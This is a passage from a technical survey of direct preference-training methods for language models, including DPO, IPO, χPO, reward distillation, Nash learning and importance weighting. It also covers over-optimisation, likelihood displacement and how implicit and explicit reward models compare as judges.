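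They also showed that IPO does not fully restore the KL penalty. The gradient of the KL divergence matches that of a squared penalty on log-ratio gaps, averaged over the current policy's samples. Direct losses apply a similar penalty, but to the collected responses, which come from μ. In the summarisation runs, the two penalties moved together when β was large and the policy stayed near its starting point. They moved together less closely when β was small, so limiting the policy's change on the collected responses no longer reliably limited the change in its samples.

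Other results are more favourable to IPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. It reports that all three methods over-optimised, but IPO did so less and generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same nominal β. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. Part of that advantage may come from the scale of β, since Tang's team found that the same β restrains IPO more than DPO.

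*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight direct methods after a similar search for each over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4o preferred IPO's output to the reference summaries 91.4% of the time and DPO's 91.2%. With Mistral 7B on general instructions, IPO had the highest length-corrected win rate of the eight on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, but SimPO, a direct method without a reference policy, came first on ArenaHard, another such benchmark.

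These comparisons suggest that the weakness Azar's team identified matters less in language models than in bandit problems, if developers tune DPO well. Choosing the best β and learning rate provides some of the regularisation that the loss lacks. But comparing each method at its best setting cannot show how badly DPO does at a poor one, which was the original concern.

### Distilling a reward model into the policy

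If an underfitted reward model protects the policy, developers could bring it back without also bringing back reinforcement learning. Fisch and colleagues proposed to do this by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. They first train an ordinary reward model r on the comparisons. They then train the policy so that the differences between its implicit rewards match the differences between the reward model's scores:

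L_distill(π) = E_{(x, y₁, y₂)} [ ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β h(y₁, y₂) )² ]

The pairs do not need preference labels. The reward model can score every response once, before policy training begins, so training is almost as simple as DPO and needs little more compute. The reward model can also be larger than the policy.

Any reward model with finite scores gives the policy a finite target, which prevents its probabilities from collapsing to 0 and 1. If the reward model scored the winner three points above the loser, the distilled policy in the two-response example would have the probabilities in the last column of the table. Apart from a factor of two in the scale of β, IPO is equivalent to distilling a reward model that scores every winner 1 and every loser 0. Distillation improves on IPO by letting the score gap vary between pairs, so the policy can separate a clear winner from its rival by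 more than it separates two responses of similar quality.

If the pairs cover all possible prompts and responses, the distilled policy is the RLHF optimum for that reward model. In practice, Fisch's team reused the responses in the comparison data. This avoids scoring the policy's own samples with the reward model, but the loss also doesn't directly constrain the policy on responses outside the data. Developers could add new unlabelled responses to improve coverage, though they would then rely on the reward model's scores for them.

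A distilled policy also inherits the reward model's mistakes. A pessimistic version of the method therefore uses several reward models and optimises for a policy that improves on π_ref even according to the least favourable of them. The training loss matches the policy to whichever reward model the policy already fits best and penalises moving probability away from the responses that π_ref produces.

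They tested these methods on Reddit summaries with a deliberate length bias. A reward model trained on human comparisons served as an oracle, relabelling all the data and later evaluating the policies. They selected training sets of 30,000 comparisons, and the share of comparisons won by the longer summary ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. When that share was 50% or less, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and distilling an ensemble of reward models generally worked best. When it was above 60%, distilling a single reward model worked best. DPO with only the pessimistic penalty had no advantage over distillation, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the reward model itself.

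The test favoured the ensemble, because the researchers knew which bias to expect. They trained its five members on subsets in which the longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, so some members did not share the bias in the full training set. They saw no gain from an ensemble built from different stages of one reward model's training.

Without an artificial bias in the data, distillation had only a small advantage over DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a Gemini model preferred DPO's replies to the starting policy's 64.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 65.8% for the ensemble. Compared directly, DPO and single-model distillation each won 48.2% of the time and otherwise tied. These results support distillation as a safeguard against skewed data more than as a general improvement on DPO.

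### Nash learning

All seven authors of the IPO paper also contributed to a method that keeps a learned judge but changes what it judges. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) that a person prefers the first. It needs no Bradley-Terry assumption and can represent cycles. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats:

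π⋆ = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to have their responses preferred.

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends less on the data distribution than a reward model does. A reward model's best-fitting scores can change with μ, as Pukdee and colleagues also showed for preferences that do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A preference model takes both responses as input and, with unlimited data and a perfect model, learns the probability that a person prefers one to the other, which does not depend on how the pair was chosen. In the example with mostly poor responses, IPO's separation of A and B shrank, but a perfect preference model would still predict that everyone prefers A.

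Munos and colleagues acknowledge that, with limited data or an imperfect model, a preference model also becomes less accurate where comparisons are scarce. They expect it to be less sensitive to the data than a reward model, but they did not measure this.

That caveat matters because Nash learning trains on the policy's own samples. Its main algorithm, Nash-MD, samples one response from the current policy and another from an opponent. The preference model compares them, and its estimate becomes the reward for a policy update with a KL penalty. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and π_ref, formed by a weighted average of their log probabilities, then rescaled. The preference model is therefore applied to responses that nobody has compared, so the method still relies on a form of the second approximation.

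The researchers proved that Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game for an idealised policy with a separate probability for every response. After T steps, the policy's KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). The proof takes the preference model as given, so it does not guarantee that people would prefer the resulting policy.

In a summarisation experiment, PaLM 2 Large compared policies trained against different opponents with an RLHF policy.

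| Opponent during training | Preferred to the RLHF policy |
|---|---|
| Blend with a weight of 0.125 on the starting policy | 59.8% |
| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Starting policy throughout | 14.8% |

The policy in the last row beat the starting policy 94.3% of the time but lost badly to RLHF. A policy can learn to beat a weak, unchanging opponent almost every time and then gain little from improving further. This is relevant to IPO, which also measures preference against a fixed source of responses.

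Munos and colleagues warned against using the results to rank Nash learning and RLHF. The two methods used different learned models to judge responses, one of which may have been better than the other, and the settings were not tuned for each method. They also noted that an online version of IPO, trained on pairs of the current policy's own responses, approximates the same equilibrium as Nash learning through self-play.

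## What direct training does with responses outside the data, from 2024

In the three-response example, the DPO loss fixes only the ratio between a and b, at three to one. Response c, whose true score is −1, can have any probability, so all four policies in this table fit the comparisons equally well.

| Policy | a | b | c | DPO loss | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives c | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
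| Trained with separate parameters | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Trained with shared parameters | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.56 | −0.21 |
| Gives almost only c | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.56 | −0.93 |

The reference policy's average true reward is 0.03, so two of these policies are worse than no training.

IPO has the same gap. Azar and colleagues show this in an appendix, using a case with three equally likely responses, of which μ produces only two. In the earlier example, with β = 1, the IPO loss makes a 1.28 times as likely as b and does not determine the probability of c.

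Their theorem that the IPO loss has a single minimum assumes that μ and π_ref can produce the same responses. Language models meet this condition, but the theorem concerns the loss averaged over all of μ, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. The loss on a finite dataset leaves a missing response as unconstrained as one that μ could never produce.

The paper reports that in one bandit experiment, IPO changed the probability of an unobserved option gradually as β changed, while DPO ignored π_ref. This seems to favour IPO, but the printed dataset contains only two judgements, A over B and B over A. With a separate parameter for each option, neither loss has a gradient on the third option's parameter, so the experiment probably included another comparison.

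### What sets the probability of c

The outcome depends on where training starts, how the parameters link the responses, and when training stops.

Suppose first that each response has its own logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability. DPO's gradient raises a's logit, lowers b's by the same amount and doesn't change c's. Starting from equal probabilities, training reaches the three-to-one ratio once a's and b's logits have each moved by 0.55. This gives the second policy in the table, in which c's probability has fallen from 33% to 30%. If π_ref had given c 90% and split the rest equally between a and b, c would have fallen to 89%.

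A language model computes the logits of all responses from the same weights, so an update that separates a from b usually moves c too. For the third policy, c's logit rises twice as fast as a's. Response c ends at 57%, and a ends slightly less likely than it started, although every update favoured a over b. If c's logit had fallen at that rate instead of rising, c would have ended at 13% and the average true reward would have been 0.59.

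How long training runs matters most when preferences look unanimous, as they do when each pair is judged only once. If annotators had always chosen a, the DPO loss would keep pushing the two logits apart. With the same shared parameters, c would have 88% of the probability by the time a's logit had risen by 2.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A year after the DPO paper, two of its authors, Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, took up its open question about over-optimisation with six others. Their study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, is the one in which IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC. The policies trained on 92,000 human comparisons, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. (The study's IPO loss aims for a gap of 1/β, twice the target in the original loss, and its SLiC loss measures log probabilities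 relative to π_ref, as DPO does.)

With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence from π_ref increased. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from π_ref and began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model was less prone to over-optimisation.

When β was small, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The policies had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repeated examples cannot have caused the decline. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, which gives it a standard error of about three percentage points, but the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes. It also appeared with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data.

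The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't establish its exact form.

Developers could not have found the peak from the usual training statistics. For models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons was clearly related to the win rate. Length was one visible symptom. Length alone explained more of the variation in the implicit reward of a policy's own summaries for small models than for large ones. Penalising length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but quality still peaked and then declined.

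### Too few constraints

The paper's main explanation extends the three-response example to the scale of language. Each comparison constrains the difference between two log ratios. A dataset of 92,000 comparisons therefore imposes at most 92,000 constraints, while the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. The researchers write the comparisons as a matrix, with a row for each comparison and a column for each possible combination of prompt and response. Each row contains +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and zeros elsewhere. Any change to the log probabilities that this matrix maps to zero leaves the loss unchanged.

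That argument proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. To test this, the researchers built a small tree in which a policy makes three successive choices among three actions, giving 27 possible paths. They fine-tuned a recurrent network on three paths, then trained it on a single comparison between two of them. Training with DPO, IPO and SLiC moved substantial probability to paths outside the data at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs differed widely in which of these paths gained probability, as expected for an underdetermined problem.

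The paper also interprets the problem token by token. A language model's logits, multiplied by β, can be read as estimates of future reward. The estimate for one token then includes a soft maximum over every possible next token, most of which appear in no comparison. As β shrinks, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary maximum, so one overestimated token has more influence on the estimates for the tokens before it. In this interpretation, DPO evaluates unseen continuations without sampling them. The paper does not test this explanation separately from the simpler one.

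### When the preferred response loses probability

DPO requires only that the preferred response gain probability relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely at once. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log probability of the preferred responses falls while the loss also falls. Other responses must then gain probability. They call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

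Some displacement is normal, so a falling log probability is not enough to show damage. Developers often fine-tune π_ref on the preferred responses, which makes those responses resemble samples from π_ref. The average of log(π/π_ref) over samples from π_ref is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy differs from π_ref. In the summarisation experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, win rates improved at first as this average fell, and declined only when it fell further.

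To see where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues applied DPO to one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Before DPO, they fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens. The table gives the largest fall in probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
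|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" to "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Included "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" to "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Included "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" to "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Included "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" to "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row has the largest fall in probability, but it is harmless because the probability went to tokens with the same meaning. In the other rows, the two answers were similar, and some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the interaction of many examples or tokens, or the initial fine-tuning. These experiments rule out the interaction because they used one prompt and one-token answers. Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

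### How similar answers help their opposite

The mechanism lies in how a language model computes its next token. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding, and its logit is the inner product of the two. To favour a preferred token over a rejected one, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction

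W(preferred) − W(rejected)

where W is a token's unembedding. Any other token whose unembedding points in that direction gains as well.

An invented one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Let the unembeddings be −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". The direction from "Never" to "No" is −2 − (−3) = +1, which is towards "Yes". Moving one unit in that direction adds −3 to the logit for "Never", −2 to the logit for "No" and +2 to the logit for "Yes".

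| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.75 |

"No" has become 2.7 times more likely relative to "Never", so the DPO loss has fallen. But the subtraction cancelled the negativity that the two answers share, and the remaining difference favours "Yes".

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings of the two texts also matter. The researchers derived a measure they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H is the sum of a response's hidden embeddings over its tokens, the score is

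CHES = ⟨ H(preferred), H(rejected) ⟩ − ‖ H(preferred) ‖²

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. This was tested on UltraFeedback by training separately on groups of 512 comparisons, with scores ranging from low to high. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, and preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which had earlier been suggested as a cause, did not predict displacement. The CHES score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so in raw data it partly reflects length.

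### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Razin's team then looked for the same effect in safety training. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, each write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The team marked refusals as preferred over other answers, and used a reward model to choose when both answers had the same label. They then trained each model with DPO on its own answers.

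On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the pairs resembled "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of two compliant answers caused the same harm. The experiment matters for the second approximation because the answers came from the models' own starting distributions, so μ = π_ref. The failure developed during training, as DPO moved probability to responses that do not appear in its loss, and text from other models did not contribute to it.

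The researchers prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest CHES scores, after correcting for length. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. A dataset of answers from many models with human labels caused no displacement, which suggests that clear contrast within a pair can matter more than whether the policy wrote the answers. The experiments used small models and a narrow task with many near-duplicate answers. DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, and Razin's team infer that displacement there is often benign.

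### A stronger penalty: χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that part of the problem is the penalty. Their method, χPO (the first letter is chi), changes one function in DPO. Where DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio z = π/π_ref, χPO uses

φ(z) = z + log z

so the loss for a pair is −log σ( β φ(z_w) − β φ(z_l) ), with the difference clipped to a fixed range.

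The new term comes from repeating DPO's derivation with a different penalty. If the penalty is the average of f(z) over responses from π_ref, the best policy satisfies r = β f′(z) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The KL divergence gives f′(z) = log z plus a constant, and half the χ² divergence gives f′(z) = z − 1, so adding the two penalties gives φ. The KL penalty is kept because, with a χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give a response zero probability, and the formula for r then no longer holds.

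χPO thus penalises the same quantity that, in the bound on reward shift, limits how far an error on the data can grow on the policy's samples.

The practical difference is large for rare responses. In the earlier example, a response is 10,000 times less likely than its alternative under π_ref but has a learned score one point higher, with β = 0.1. The optimal policy gives this response about 69% of the probability under the KL penalty. Under the combined penalty, its probability grows only about ninefold from its value under π_ref, to less than 0.1%. This prevents a failure if the extra point is an error, but it also means the policy barely learns to use the response if it really is better.

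The paper also constructs an example with four responses. A safe response has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.5 under π_ref. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. The fourth response also has a reward of 0. The learner knows all this except which rare response has the reward of 1. With n = 10, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrong. The results of a wrong guess at β = 0.1 are as follows.

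| Policy | Safe response | Wrongly favoured response | Other two | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

In the example, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data, so likelihood displacement occurs too. In this case, the cause is wrong extrapolation to unseen responses.

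### What the guarantee requires

For any comparison policy π′, Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO's average true reward falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √( C log(|Π|/δ) / n )

if β suits π′. Here C is the average of π′/π_ref over the responses of π′, R is the range of the true rewards, V limits the gaps between implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce. The important feature is that C depends on π′ alone. Data that cover one good policy are enough to compete with it, even if they cover other policies poorly, which is not enough for DPO. Since C = 1 for π_ref itself, χPO should also never end up much worse than its starting point.

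The bound is too loose to certify a real training run, because e^(2R) is about 22,000 if true rewards span five points. The best β also depends on C, which developers do not know.

The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that π_ref wrote the compared responses. The second assumption fails in the three-response example, so χPO's loss, like DPO's, leaves c undetermined. The Bradley-Terry assumption cannot simply be dropped. The researchers prove that when preferences may contain cycles, no algorithm can succeed merely because the data cover the best policy. Their protection against the second approximation therefore depends on the first approximation.

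They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the two methods are statistically indistinguishable. A poor choice of β or too much training does far less harm with χPO. It still over-optimised at β = 0.05, where its win rate fell by eight points between two and four passes.

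### Reweighting the comparisons

A different repair keeps DPO's penalty and changes how much each comparison counts. Direct losses approximate the KL penalty well only while the policy stays near the distribution that produced the data. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, correct for this by multiplying the loss on each pair by

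w = ( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) × ( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

This is importance sampling, the same reweighting that earlier turned an average error under μ into one under π. If the responses come from π_ref, and π_ref can produce every response that π can, the weighted loss has the same expected value as a loss on labelled pairs from the current policy. The gradient of the weighted loss's squared part then matches the gradient of the KL penalty.

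In the earlier example of a DPO training step, the preferred response had gained 2 nats and the rejected one had lost 3, so the weight is e^(2 − 3), or 0.37. If both had lost 5 nats, the weight would be e^(−10), and the pair would hardly affect training. Without the weighting, pairs whose responses had already become much less likely would continue to displace probability.

The weights can also become very large. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely. The researchers therefore cap the weight. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, but their description implies the smaller.) The best cap in their tests was about 2.7. With a cap that low, the method mostly reduces the influence of some pairs, and its estimate is no longer unbiased.

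The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries and used a gold reward model to label the data and judge the results. At β = 0.01, the performance of DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Weighted DPO levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and, like χPO, did not decline. For dialogue and general instructions, they used β = 0.05 and one pass through the data.

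| Method | Win rate on Anthropic dialogues (GPT-4) | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 66.5% | 5.8% |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% |
| Weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.3% |

The gains over DPO are modest, and the same β restrains χPO more than DPO, so comparing them at one shared β does not show how well each method can do. The supervised loss helped little here and did not prevent over-optimisation on the summaries at β = 0.01. Huang and colleagues had predicted this by proving that DPO with such a loss can still fail when the data cover the responses poorly.

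Reweighting also adds no information about responses that nobody compared. In the three-response example, it can change how strongly training separates a from b, but no weight applies to c.

### What a low DPO loss guarantees

The newest theory of DPO makes the limit explicit. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study what follows when the DPO loss is close to its lowest possible value. Their measure of success, contextual preference accuracy, is how often the policy has raised the probability of the response people prefer relative to the other one, compared with π_ref. They prove that

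shortfall in accuracy ≤ √( 2 × excess loss )

where the excess loss is measured against the best possible predictor of preferences. An excess of 0.005, for example, limits the shortfall to ten percentage points.

The paper divides the excess into three parts. The first comes from limited capacity, and a larger network can reduce it. The second comes from sampling, and more comparisons can reduce it. The third remains when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. To measure this third part, the paper adds the log-odds around a triangle of responses, A against B, B against C and C against A. Under Bradley-Terry the sum is always zero. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time, the sum is ln 3, or about 1.10. The paper's bound on the third part is the average squared sum over random triples, divided by 24.

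When these three responses are equally common in the data, the bound on the excess loss is 0.011, which gives a bound of 15 percentage points on the shortfall. The actual shortfall is zero, because a single score per response can still rank A above B above C. The source of error is real, but the bound can greatly overstate its effect on accuracy.

Every average in these results is over the distribution that produced the comparisons. Wills and colleagues note that both responses in a pair may lose probability while their ratio improves, and that high accuracy does not show that the output is better. Applied to a and b, their measure gives the highest possible score both to the policy that never produces c and to the policy that produces it 96% of the time.

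## Implicit and explicit reward models compared as judges, 2024 to 2026

Direct training and RLHF both have to generalise from the collected responses to new ones. A DPO policy gives every response an implicit reward, so it can judge which of two responses is better, just as an explicit reward model can. If both learn from the same comparisons and start from the same language model, their accuracy on new comparisons shows which generalises better.

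*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) contrasts explicit reward models, which suffer from distribution shift, with DPO's implicit reward, which "remains inherently aligned with the policy throughout optimization". This is true in the sense that every policy, good or bad, is the optimum of its own implicit reward, but it does not imply that the implicit reward agrees with people about new responses.

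The question also matters in practice because developers use implicit rewards to label new comparisons. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes implicit reward models that score the individual steps of a solution despite learning only from labels on whole answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that a DPO implicit reward exists only after training. Developers therefore can't test it before they train the policy, whereas they can test an explicit reward model first.

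### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three datasets: Anthropic's dialogues, UltraFeedback, or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots. They tested it on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on five other datasets, which included summaries and long answers to questions. Changing the dataset usually involves both prompt shift and response shift. The table averages their results over the three language models.

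| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

Implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate on the dataset they were trained on, with the explicit model more accurate in 52.4% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in 95.2% of experiments, and the implicit models' accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most.

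That gap is small compared with the drop both kinds of model showed on other datasets, which was about 10 percentage points for the explicit models and about 13 for the implicit ones.

Lin's team also tested the two shifts separately, using Gemma-2B. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests. The response shift test comes close to the second approximation, but the responses came from Llama-3-8B, not from the DPO policy acting as the judge.

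There were exceptions. When Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. When it was trained on Anthropic's dialogues, the implicit reward was about five points less accurate on Nectar and Chatbot Arena.

### How one comparison changes other scores

The two kinds of reward model can share everything except the last step, which turns text into a score. An explicit model applies a linear head to h(y), the hidden representation of the whole prompt and response. An implicit model adds up the log ratios of the response's tokens. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked out how one training step on a comparison between y_w and y_l changes each kind of model's score for another response, y.

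To keep the formulas simple, they assumed that training changes only the last layer: the linear head of the explicit model, or the unembeddings of the implicit one. For the explicit model, the change is

Δr(y) = η g ⟨ h(y), h(y_w) − h(y_l) ⟩

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The score of y rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the winner's than with the loser's. The exact words matter only through h, and language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations. A paraphrase of the winner should therefore gain too.

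For the implicit model, the formula pairs every token of y with every token of the two compared responses. Each pair contributes the inner product of the hidden representations of the text before the two tokens, multiplied by

ρ = 1[same token] − p₁ − p₂ + s

Here p₁ is the probability of y's token in the other token's context, p₂ is the probability of the other token in y's context, and s is the inner product of the two next-token distributions. The formula adds the winner's contributions and subtracts the loser's.

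ρ is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that has the same meaning as the winner but uses different words.

An invented example with a single prompt shows the effect. Suppose that annotators preferred "Yes" to "No", and that each answer is represented by a single number: 1 for "Yes", 0.8 for "Certainly", −1 for "No" and −0.9 for "Never". The table leaves out the constants that set the size of the step.

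| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in explicit score | Change in implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (preferred) | 0.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| "Certainly" | 0.3 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| "No" (rejected) | 0.2 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| "Never" | 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The explicit model has learned to rank "Certainly" above "Never". The implicit model has lowered its scores for both by the same amount, because the step changed only the unembeddings of "Yes" and "No". "Certainly" and "Never" only lost some probability to those two answers.

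### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues formalised this in a theorem about pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training. The theorem assumes that training changes only the last layer, that every training response is a single token, that the learning rate is small enough, and that both kinds of model can fit the training comparisons perfectly.

On such pairs, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training, with ties counted as half correct. Better hidden representations do not help, because training never changes the unembeddings of unseen tokens. The explicit model eventually ranks a pair correctly if the pair is also ranked correctly by the linear rule that separates winners from losers in the training data by the widest margin. This guarantee depends on the quality of the representations, so an explicit model with poor ones could still fail.

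These assumptions are far from ordinary practice. Developers usually train all layers, and a response of several hundred tokens shares most of its vocabulary with the training data. The theorem gives one reason why implicit rewards might generalise worse, but it cannot be used to predict how much worse.

### Agreement in other words

The researchers tested the prediction with all parameters trainable, using short prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". In training, the preferred answer was always one that agreed. They then tested the reward models on new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope".

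| Answers | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1 | 0.019 |

The figures are averages over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

The theorem predicts an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing, so it does not fully explain an accuracy of 0.02. The implicit models had learned something that reversed the ranking, perhaps partly because of how the answers were worded. Two of the four original disagreeing answers began with "My" and no original agreeing answer did, so training would have made "My" less likely as an opening. Both paraphrased agreeing answers, however, began with "My". This fits the claim that implicit rewards depend on exact tokens, but it also makes the test unusually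 harsh, and different paraphrases might have given a less extreme figure.

### Chat, mathematics and code

Razin's team then trained both kinds of model on real comparisons, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One training set had 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and the other had 1,000 from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to math problems. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. They also tested the models on the math and code parts of RewardBench.

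| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
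| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The clearest support for the theory comes from the models trained on mathematics. The explicit and implicit models were both about 97% accurate on held-out RewardMATH comparisons. On a second collection of mathematics solutions, the explicit models stayed accurate, but the implicit ones did no better than chance.

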